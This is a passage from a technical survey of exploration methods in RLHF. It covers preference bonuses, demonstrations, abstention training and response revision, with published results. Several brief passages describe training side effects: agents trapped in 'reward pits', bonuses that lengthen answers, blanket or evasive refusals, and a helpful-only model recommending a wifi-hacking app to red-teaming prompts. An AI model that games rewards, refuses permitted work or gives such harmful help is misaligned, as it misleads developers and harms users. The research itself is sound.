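The factor exp(2R) remains in XPO's guarantee because a comparison provides little information when one response is much better than the other. Suppose a plain, civil note about the boiler beats a threatening one 99.9% of the time, and a civil note with useful details beats the threatening one 99.99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the detailed note would beat the plain one about 91% of the time, and a dozen or so comparisons between them would probably show that it is better. But if annotators compare each civil note only with the threatening one, the plain note loses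 once in 1,000 comparisons and the detailed one once in 10,000. Telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons, and that number grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point of reward that both civil notes have over the threatening one.

XPO has this problem because one response in every pair comes from the reference model. As the policy improves, its response wins nearly every time, so the comparisons become less informative.

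Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, replace the fixed reference model with a series of stronger opponents. Their method, SE-POPO, trains the policy against one opponent for a whole stage, then uses the resulting policy as the opponent in the next stage. They also base the bonus on the probability of beating the opponent instead of on the reward, which avoids converting small differences in win rate into large differences in reward.

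When the opponent is weak, each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount, so training needs about R stages, where R is the reward range. The required number of comparisons then grows with R⁷ instead of exponentially. For a reward range of 10, the factor falls from e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, to 10 million. The proof assumes a simplified linear model of preferences and an ideal policy that is not too far from the reference model.

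Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested different choices of opponent. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the original reference model, it was −2.63. The win rates were almost the same, at 92.5% and 91.7%. A developer who mixes in old snapshots for variety can therefore expect some comparisons to be too easy to be useful.

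Sampling both responses from the current policy can also fail. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) study VPO, a relative of XPO that samples this way, on a problem with one good response and two poor ones. VPO's bonus keeps favoring the poor responses because their value relative to the good one is uncertain, and comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays far from the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in R/β. Li and Yan prove that their alternative, which compares a response from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it, avoids this exponential delay. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and they did not test the method on language models.

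### Measured gains

Later methods differ mainly in how they decide that a response is unfamiliar. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Bai from the one who led the Anthropic study) introduces COPO, which estimates how often similar responses have appeared. Each time a response appears, COPO labels it +1 or −1 at random and trains a small network to predict the label. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels so far. After one appearance, the square of that average is 1. After 100 appearances, the labels mostly cancel and the square is about 0.01. The squared prediction therefore estimates 1/n, where n is the number of appearances, without storing a count. The network takes the language model's internal representation of the response as input, so a close paraphrase can count as a repeat.

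Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, also uses internal representations. It treats each comparison as a direction in the space of these representations and gives a larger bonus to directions with few past comparisons.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind some earlier methods. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, the bonus formula behind VPO and another method does not change the final policy. With some other penalties, it favors responses that the reference model already gives often. The practical versions of these methods avoid the flaw only because they approximate the formula. Li and colleagues' own bonus, GEB, pushes up the probability of responses more strongly when the reference model rarely produces them.

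All these methods have results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges one model's answers against another's on the same instructions. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each row compares three rounds of online DPO with three rounds of the bonus method.

| Method | Starting model | Online DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
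| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| GEB (best of three variants) | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 36.1 | 41.6 |

The gains range from 2 to about 5 points. All are positive, which is encouraging, but Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift the win rate by 3 to 4 points. One of the three GEB variants scored below DPO. Some bonuses also make answers longer, probably because making an answer longer is an easy way to make it differ from earlier ones. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

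Drawing more samples can compete with adding an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues compared XPO with a publicly available model that started from the same base. Its developers used no bonus, but drew eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and trained on the best and worst. This model beat XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 to 29.4) but lost to it on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (23.1 to 27.2). For a developer who can easily draw many samples and has a reliable reward model, it is hard to say which method is better. But if the reward model scores partially compliant responses too low, selecting the best and worst of eight will put them on the rejected side.

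Li and colleagues ran the most relevant test for rare behavior. From a set of math problems, they removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. After training on the remaining 12,000, they measured pass@16 on three benchmarks. The average was 56.9% with DPO and 62.8% with the best GEB variant. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the corresponding figures were 23.2% and 29.5%.

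This is good evidence that a bonus can help with uncommon successes, but the successes were not necessarily very rare. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that it fails both attempts and the problem stays in the set. DEPO's results on programming problems also suggest that the benefit may shrink as problems get harder. Its gain over DPO was 4.9 percentage points on easy problems and 4.3 on medium ones, but only 1.0 on hard ones.

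### Exploration when the model almost never succeeds

Qu and colleagues used a much stricter definition of difficulty, collecting math problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts, each up to 32,000 tokens long. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. They then tried several standard ways of increasing exploration, but none made noticeably more problems solvable.

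An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. In one test, entropy grew out of control early in training and never recovered. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to the share under ordinary training.

Looser clipping had a similar result. GRPO normally limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability, and relaxing this limit should give a rare success more effect. Qu and colleagues argue that one large step toward unfamiliar tokens makes the model less confident in its usual tokens without teaching it the successful response. Later samples become more random, and further updates make the problem worse.

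They also trained directly for pass@k, which rewards the policy if any of k attempts succeeds. Larger values of k consistently gave worse results. When every attempt fails, pass@k and the ordinary reward are both zero, so pass@k provides no extra information. When one attempt does succeed, the objective gives some of the credit to the failures sampled with it, which weakens the signal from a rare success.

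Adding easier problems was the most surprising failure, since they might be expected to teach useful skills. When the researchers mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first but leveled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Problems with a 60% success rate made the final result even worse.

To find out why, they trained on just one hard and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. The paper is inconsistent about whether a closely related easy problem helped slightly or still caused a delay, but it did less harm than the unrelated one.

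Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, in which training keeps improving whatever already earns reward at the expense of everything else. In the simple policy model from earlier, the expected push toward a correct answer is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for a problem with a 30% success rate. At a 0.01% success rate, it is about 0.0001, roughly 2,000 times smaller. Because both problems share the same parameters, the easy one determines almost all of the change to them.

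Easier problems can still help, as they did with Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, but how closely the tasks are related seems to matter more than how easy they are.

The same interference might occur in chat training. If a developer mixes a few requests like the one about the dog with thousands of ordinary ones, average reward could rise while partial compliance stays as rare as before. This is a guess, because Qu and colleagues tested only math problems on one small model. Tracking partial compliance separately from average reward would reveal the problem.

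They did not test XPO or its relatives, so their results don't show that those methods fail. But a preference bonus, too, teaches a behavior only after the policy has produced it and a judge has preferred it. Giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution did help on the hard problems, and a later section covers this.

### Different wording is not different behavior

A sampler can produce 64 differently worded refusals and no response that partially complies. This set would still count as varied by most measures of diversity.

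An entropy bonus can reward varied wording more than new behavior. Suppose a refusal has 20 places where the model chooses between two synonyms at random. This gives about a million possible refusals and an entropy of 20 bits. If the policy learned to partially comply half of the time, with the same freedom of wording, its entropy would rise by one bit. If it still always refused but had two more synonym choices, its entropy would rise by two bits. The bonus would therefore be larger for the extra synonyms, even though they make no difference to the user.

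Bonuses based on the probability of whole responses have a similar weakness, because a reworded refusal is also a response that the policy has rarely produced. They might still help if nearly all of the reference model's responses are refusals. The easiest way to make all these refusals less likely may be to lower the probability of their shared opening, such as "I'm sorry, but". The policy would then start more responses in other ways, some of which could lead to partial or full compliance with the harmful request.

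COPO and DEPO may detect paraphrases better because they use internal representations. But these representations also reflect topic, tone and length, so either method can classify a response as new for reasons unrelated to the behavior the developer wants.

None of the bonus studies' main results show whether new kinds of behavior appeared. Li and colleagues measured diversity with distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences in the responses that are not repeats. For two-word sequences, it was 0.270 with DPO and 0.274 with the best GEB variant. Even a large increase would have shown only more varied wording. Zhang and colleagues found that DEPO's comparisons were spread more widely through the space of representations, but did not report which behaviors accounted for the spread. The other studies relied mostly on win rates, rewards and benchmark scores. GEB's improvement on hard math comes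 closest, because the trained model solved more problems, but that is not a new kind of behavior in the way that starting to ask questions would be.

A developer could test this by training one policy with DPO and another with a bonus, using the same number of comparisons for each. The developer would then sample 64 responses from each policy to each of several hundred requests that mix acceptable and harmful parts. A classifier would sort the responses into refusal, full compliance, open partial compliance and silent omission of the harmful part. The important result is the share of requests for which each policy produces at least one openly partial response.

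The same classifier can improve the candidate pool without any bonus. Suppose 1% of responses to a request partially comply. If the developer samples two responses and shows both to an annotator, at least one partially complies about 2% of the time. If the developer samples 64, sorts them by kind and shows the annotator two of different kinds, always including partial compliance when it appears, the figure rises to 47%. The annotator still makes only one comparison, but the developer has to generate 62 more samples and classify them all. If only one response in a million partially complied, however, 64 samples would include one only about once in 16,000 requests, and the developer would do better to write some examples.

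## Writing demonstrations of the missing behavior

Researchers met this problem in video games before chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons, and the agent trained on its output. In some runs, the agent also learned to imitate recordings of an expert player.

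Without the recordings, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Both games require a long series of correct moves before the player earns any points, so in many pairs of clips the agent earned nothing in either clip. Judging errors did not cause the failure, because a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in these runs. With the recordings, agents learned to play both games. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent reached only about 3,000 points, compared with the expert's average of 33,220.

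Unlike the program, a human annotator can see that an agent is heading toward a key and reward it before it scores. Ibarz and colleagues tried this with contractors, in runs that also used the recordings. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but their feedback created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless movements. On Montezuma's Revenge the contractors also penalized deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. Something similar could happen in chat if raters reward refusals for sounding warmer, hoping to lead the policy toward partial compliance. The policy may learn only to refuse more warmly.

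The expert's recordings lowered scores in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points. Agents trained only on comparisons scored about 1,600, while those also trained on the recordings scored about 1,200. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out imitation during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A developer therefore needs some idea of whether the model will eventually outperform the demonstrator.

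On Private Eye, an agent trained with both imitation and comparisons did worse than one trained with imitation alone, unless the recordings were also included in the comparisons as clips preferred to the agent's own. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) turned this into a general method, in which the reward model learns to rank a demonstration above anything the agent does.

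### One recording, used differently

Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that an agent pressing buttons at random in the game earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They solved this problem with one recording of play, about 15 minutes long, without training the agent to imitate it. The agent started each attempt at a point near the end of the recording, where a short series of moves earned a reward. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from that point, training moved the starting point a little earlier, and repeated this until the agent was starting from the beginning of the game.

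Like searching for a response one token at a time, this replaces one long search with many short ones. In a simple test problem, the time needed grew with the square of the number of correct moves instead of exponentially. The trained agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording, but its average fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its moves. The method also worked much worse on the games Gravitar and Pitfall.

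The result distinguishes copying a demonstration from using it to put the learner where ordinary reinforcement learning will find a reward. For a language model, the second use would mean letting the policy continue from partway through a good response.

### What happened when Llama learned Qwen's habits

For a language model, imitation usually means SFT, which works on rare responses because the policy doesn't have to sample them first. In the simple policy model from earlier, reinforcement learning gives a clarifying question with a probability of 0.00001 an expected push of about 0.00001, while an SFT demonstration of the same question gives it a push of 1 minus its probability, or 0.99999.

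After SFT, the behavior can still be unreliable, as long as it appears often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. The best-known test of this is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), who trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

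The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting an intermediate goal, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. Qwen's scores improved as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of these habits but still rarely backtracked.

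Two models can differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues then changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 puzzles while using specified habits, fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of the solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained no reasoning, or filler of the same length as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone do not explain the gain. Training on empty reasoning also made Qwen stop using the habits it already had, so careless demonstrations can evidently remove a behavior.

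After the examples had taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common, while the other two declined. But when the examples taught only backtracking and one of the habits that declined, both persisted. A demonstrated behavior may therefore fade if the model has learned another that earns the same reward more easily.

Surprisingly, Llama did as well after training on examples with the right habits but only wrong answers as it did after training on the ordinary set. However, the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers, so it could fix the errors while keeping the habits. Later preference training might likewise polish a clumsy complaint letter, because annotators can see that it is clumsy, but it would not fix a wrong name for the village headmaster, which they can't recognize as wrong.

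Examples of solved puzzles might teach habits useful only for puzzles, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen did. A control version trained on similar text with few of the habits improved much less. This is good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, although all the tests used one puzzle and models with 3 billion parameters.

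Other projects suggest that demonstrations matter most when the starting model almost never succeeds. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes. The base model's success rate was near zero, and reinforcement learning gave poor results without SFT first. By contrast, in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), an agent that answers questions by searching reached about the same final accuracy with or without SFT, though without SFT it sometimes collapsed into garbled output during training.

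### Why did Granite never say "I don't know"?

Abstention seems easy for a model to find, since it takes only three words. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) rewarded it directly, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an intermediate value for "I don't know". The prompt also told the model to answer only if certain.

On open-ended math problems, IBM's small model Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct abstained 0.03% of the time before training and 0.0% after reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried SFT before reinforcement learning, using two sets of examples. One set replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", and the other replaced the correct answers to questions that Granite had answered wrongly. The last column below is the average reward per question, calculated from the other columns.

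| Training | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.32 |
| SFT with random abstentions first | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | −0.11 |
| SFT with abstentions on missed questions first | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | −0.35 |
| SFT with abstentions on missed questions first | −0.25 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% | −0.22 |

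Jha and colleagues attribute the 0.0% to insufficient exploration, meaning that Granite abstained too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior. This is plausible, because they trained on about 8,000 questions and sampled eight responses to each, so one pass at the starting rate would contain about 19 abstentions among 64,000 responses. Training would have discouraged many of those, since a single abstention in a group of eight, with its reward of −0.25, beats the average only if at most two of the other seven answers are correct.

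The different rewards in the first three rows don't explain the difference in abstention, because the models that had SFT first abstained far more even though they earned less for it. At the same reward of −0.25, the abstention rate was 0.0% without SFT first and 81.2% with it. The small test set doesn't explain the difference either. Jha and colleagues describe a test set of around 100 questions, and zero abstentions on a set that size would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, which is far below 39%. With so few questions, though, the gap between 39% and 44.4% may be chance.

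A second possible explanation is that abstaining would have lowered Granite's average reward. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Abstaining earns −0.25, which is better only when p is below 37.5%. After reinforcement learning alone, Granite answered 66% of questions correctly. If it couldn't tell which questions it would get wrong, always answering was the best policy, and perfect exploration would not have changed that.

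The reward sweep for the model trained on missed questions supports this explanation. When the reward for abstaining was −0.95, hardly better than the reward for a wrong answer, the model answered almost everything. It was right on about 27% of the questions it answered, compared with 46% for Granite before any training. The SFT stage or the training that followed it had apparently made the model worse at math. For a model that is right 27% of the time, abstaining on an average question has a higher expected reward than answering once the reward for abstaining rises above about −0.46. The model abstained on 26% of questions at −0.6, 44.4% at −0.5 and 81.2% at −0.25.

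Granite behaved similarly on multiple-choice medical questions, where it already abstained 6.6% of the time before training, so exploration was not a problem. It answered about 47% correctly. After reinforcement learning alone, it abstained 7% of the time when the reward for abstaining was −0.25 and 78% when the reward was 0. At those rewards, abstaining is the better choice when the chance of answering correctly is below 37.5% and 50%, respectively. So abstention jumped when the threshold passed the model's average accuracy, as it would if the model could barely predict which questions it would miss.

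Exploration may still have been part of the problem on the math questions. Training the original Granite on them with an abstention reward of 0.5 would test this, since abstaining would then be worthwhile whenever p is below 75%. If the model still never abstained, exploration would be the likely cause. Jha and colleagues report only the −0.25 setting for reinforcement learning alone on math.

*Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to generate useful memories for an agent or to abstain by outputting a special token. When that token started with a probability of about 50%, the abstention rate settled within about 100 training steps. When it started near zero, the abstention rate rose slowly to about 21% and stayed below the other version's rate. A low starting probability can therefore hold back abstention even when the reward favors it, though it did not prevent abstention here.

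After SFT, the models in Jha and colleagues' study abstained, but they scored lower on the reward they were trained on than the model that never abstained. Selective abstention should also raise accuracy on the questions a model does answer, but that accuracy fell from 66% without SFT to 57% after SFT with random abstentions and 39% after SFT with abstentions on missed questions (both SFT runs at −0.5).

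### Who writes, how many, and what else goes in

In the studies above, another language model often writes the examples, because it is inexpensive and follows detailed instructions. It can also construct behaviors that rarely occur naturally. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) aimed to make a model restart its reasoning after getting lost, which the base model hardly ever did. The paper used GPT-4o to insert a few steps of bad reasoning, followed by a restart, into existing solutions.

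The model in training can write its own examples if it sometimes shows the behavior. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) sampled responses from the base model and kept 2,000 that passed a filter, partly to avoid copying a more capable model. Training on these responses stabilized the later reinforcement learning. If the behavior never appears, a developer can have the model revise its responses or prompt it for the behavior, which the next two sections discuss. Human writers are most useful when no available model shows the behavior well, or when the developer has not yet decided exactly what a good response looks like. Partial compliance may be such a case.

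The number of demonstrations is often small. Qu's string puzzles needed 100 to 300 examples of combined operations, and Gandhi and colleagues used 1,000 solutions. Nobody has a general rule for how many to use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) found that about half of the systems it covers skip SFT before reinforcement learning, and it describes the best amount of SFT as an open question.

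The demonstrations need to make the new behavior common enough to be sampled, but not so common that the old one disappears. If the policy shows the new behavior 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight contain both behaviors, so GRPO can learn from them. At 30%, the figure is 94%, so there is little to gain from going further. At 99%, it falls to 8%, because most groups no longer contain the old behavior. A model that has learned to output "I don't know" for nearly every question rarely samples an answer, so reinforcement learning has trouble bringing answers back. This may have contributed to the high abstention rates in Jha and colleagues' runs. They attribute those rates to the SFT data, in which about 60% of the examples based on missed questions were abstentions. For future work they suggest 20% to 30% for that set and 10% to 20% for random abstentions, but they haven't tested either.

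The remaining examples should show when the behavior is wrong. A set of demonstrations for partial compliance might include a few hundred mixed requests like the one about the dog. It should also include requests for ordinary complaint letters, which the model writes in full, and requests only for poison, which it refuses. Without the ordinary letters, the model might learn to end every complaint to the council by refusing to hurt animals.

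Even training on a balanced set may not generalize as hoped. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on 1,000 refusals and 1,000 correct answers. The refusals all came from questions where the model's invented answer had little to do with what it had learned about the subject. On questions where the invented answer drew on real associations with the subject, the trained model refused only 33% of the time. For example, a model that has learned a lot about a village and its school may still invent the headmaster's name.

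### The writer doesn't know what the model knows

A person can write a good complaint letter without knowing anything about the model, but a good demonstration of abstention depends on which facts the model has learned. Suppose a writer looks up the village school's second headmaster in the county archive and writes the correct name as a demonstration. If the fact was not in the model's training data, training on this example makes the model more likely to produce a specific name when asked about an unfamiliar subject. The opposite error is to write "I don't know" for a fact that is obscure to the writer but that the model has learned.

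In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the first error. They split answers written by volunteers into individual claims and tested whether the base model Qwen3-4B could recall each one. For every claim, they asked five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. About a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge failed this test.

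They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the model. Afterward, each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
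| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 demonstrations of refusal, but these had a large effect only when the other examples didn't train the model to guess. A developer who adds several hundred excellent examples of abstention to an ordinary SFT dataset could therefore see little change. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers in the sets differed somewhat in length.

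Despite the improvement, the first model gave fewer supported claims in total than the second (2,679 compared with 4,268) because it wrote fewer biographies. A related version, trained on answers rewritten to remove unknown claims, refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test. Most of those prompts asked for creative writing, such as poems, which didn't require the model to know any particular fact.

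A model's own responses can include made-up claims, so using them as demonstrations doesn't limit the demonstrations to knowledge the model already has. Becker and colleagues tried this method without checking the responses, and it was no better than ordinary SFT.

### Labels that fit one model

In an earlier method, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023; not the Zhang behind DEPO) gave a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, so another model would get different labels. Jha and colleagues based their set of missed questions on this method.

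In the main version, the example keeps the correct answer even when the model answered incorrectly, so the model trains on both an admission of doubt and a fact it may not have learned. An alternative version replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to abstention.

R-Tuning also has a version that needs no answer key. It samples ten answers to each question from the model and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This suits the headmaster question, since ten samples would probably give several different names, but it would fail if the model invented the same name every time. In most of the researchers' comparisons, this version did better than the one with the answer key.

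R-Tuning clearly teaches models to express doubt, but it is less certain that they express it about the right questions. On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about made-up concepts, R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the time. Ordinarily fine-tuned models refused at most 35% of the time, even with a prompt that permitted refusal. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on such a test. On answerable questions, Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For questions about factual relations in topics absent from training, R-Tuned models scored between 13 points higher and 3 points lower than ordinarily fine-tuned ones, depending on the model.

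The labels can also go out of date. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) points out that fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, so a question labeled unknown at the start may become known during training. Training on the old label then teaches the model to refuse a question it could answer. The paper proposes testing the model's knowledge before and after a trial round of fine-tuning and using the changes to choose better examples. At a minimum, a developer should not reuse one model's labels for the next model.

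### A recent recipe

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to say "I don't know" when a question cannot be answered and to explain what is missing. For example, a math problem might ask for x² + y without defining y. The demonstrations are 4,600 responses by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to answerable and unanswerable questions.

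After SFT, the model trains with GRPO on a mixture of about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of the problem, as judged by a small model, earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. The model also earns a separate reward for using the right format.

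| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

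Reinforcement learning alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions almost as much as the full recipe did. The starting model already abstained on 9.4% of them, and at that rate more than half of groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. Correct explanations started at 0.6% and would appear in only about one group in 20. The demonstrations mainly added these explanations. For other behaviors, a developer can check which part of the behavior is missing and write examples of that part.

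More demonstrations were not a substitute for reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues instead used SFT on the reinforcement learning questions, with DeepSeek-V3's responses as added demonstrations, correct explanations rose to 63.6%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 47.1%. Without the penalty for unnecessary abstention, the full recipe's rate of abstaining on answerable questions rose from 20.4% to 36.2%. A version trained without unanswerable questions abstained on only 4.4% of those in the test, less than the starting model did.

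The gain in explanations may be somewhat inflated, because the same DeepSeek-V3 pipeline produced both the training examples and the reference explanations for the test. On two benchmarks from other researchers, which measure only abstention, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. It is also unclear how much new ability the demonstrations supplied, because putting five examples in the starting model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4% without any training.

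This reward would be a bad choice for the question about the village headmaster. The question has an answer that this model happens not to know, so it would count as answerable under the recipe. An invented name would score 0 and an honest "I don't know" would score −1. To teach abstention on such questions, a developer would have to find the ones this particular model cannot answer, as R-Tuning does, and reward abstention on them more than a wrong answer.

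## Adding candidates from editors, revision and other models

A demonstration teaches the policy to produce a response but does not teach the reward model how that response compares with alternatives. A developer can do both by adding the response to the candidate pool, where annotators can prefer it to the policy's usual responses. The reward model then learns from comparisons that include the behavior and can score it when the policy later produces it.

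### Editing the best response available

Annotators are the simplest source of better candidates. For its Llama 3 models, Meta let annotators improve the response they had just chosen, either by rewriting it or by prompting the model with feedback. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

In the dog example, the annotator would pick the blanket refusal over the response that recommends a poison, then add a finished complaint letter to the refusal. The data would still show that refusing is better than recommending a poison, and would also show that helping with the complaint is better than refusing everything.

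If editing is optional, annotators may mostly polish responses that were already good. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, requires editing when no candidate is good enough. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that the company's three best models write five responses to each prompt. Annotators rank these and also give each an absolute score for helpfulness, fluency and safety, which lets them record that every candidate was bad. If all five score low, annotators have to modify the answer until it meets the standard.

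The reward model also trains on the absolute scores. Lin and colleagues warn that with the Bradley-Terry formula alone, the gap between a perfect response and a bad one can be smaller than the gap between two bad ones.

One of Baichuan's filters may remove the prompts whose responses most need rewriting. Before annotators see the responses, a language model scores them, and the company drops any prompt whose responses all score high or all score about the same. Five refusals of the dog request would probably get similar scores, so no annotator would see them. A developer who copies this procedure should drop prompts with similar scores only if those scores are also high.

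In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators wrote feedback on each response, and a different person edited the response using the feedback from the three who agreed most. The resulting dataset has 14,461 edited responses. Outside coding, editing changed the average response length by fewer than 100 characters.

Many early editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. These edits tended to shorten the response, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Wang and colleagues also excluded responses that most annotators had rated "not helpful", since an editor would have to rewrite them entirely. A blanket refusal could easily get that rating. Editing only decent responses improves behaviors that models almost have, but it leaves out many cases where the behavior is missing altogether.

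### Letting the model revise its own response

A model can also edit its own work. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often gave harmful answers to red-teaming prompts. Anthropic then asked the model to criticize its answer according to a written principle and to rewrite the answer using that criticism. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model first names an app for doing so, but in its revision it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble.

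Revision can produce responses that the model would rarely give to the user's message alone, because a better answer is much more likely after a bad answer, a criticism and a request to rewrite. Anthropic collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random from a set of 16 each time. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions and on ordinary helpful responses. The main purpose was to shift the model's responses before reinforcement learning and "to reduce the need for exploration".

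The fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each prompt, and an AI judge compared those rather than comparing the revisions with the original answers. Every harmlessness comparison was therefore between two responses from the model about to be trained, which avoids several problems described below.

The final models were almost never evasive, but it is hard to tell how much the revisions contributed, because Anthropic had also replaced the crowdworkers as judges, and their labels had tended to favor evasive answers. The criticisms seem to matter less than the rewriting. For large models, asking for a revision without a criticism first worked nearly as well, and many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated.

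The choice of principle probably matters more for partial compliance. Anthropic's principles were about harm, and each further revision raised harmlessness scores but lowered helpfulness scores. The revised wifi answer openly declines but does not help the user get online legally. Producing partial compliance would require a principle for identifying the acceptable part of the request that the response left undone.

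Self-revision can also spread a model's bad habits. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, using about 10,000 revised conversations for SFT and 5,000 comparisons for DPO. Attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. But scores on a general chat benchmark fell by 9.8%, mostly because replies to follow-up questions got worse, and the model sometimes ended a response by repeating the same polite farewell.

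Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revisions used for SFT and concluded that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because nobody had cleaned the revisions and a simple filter might have prevented the problem.

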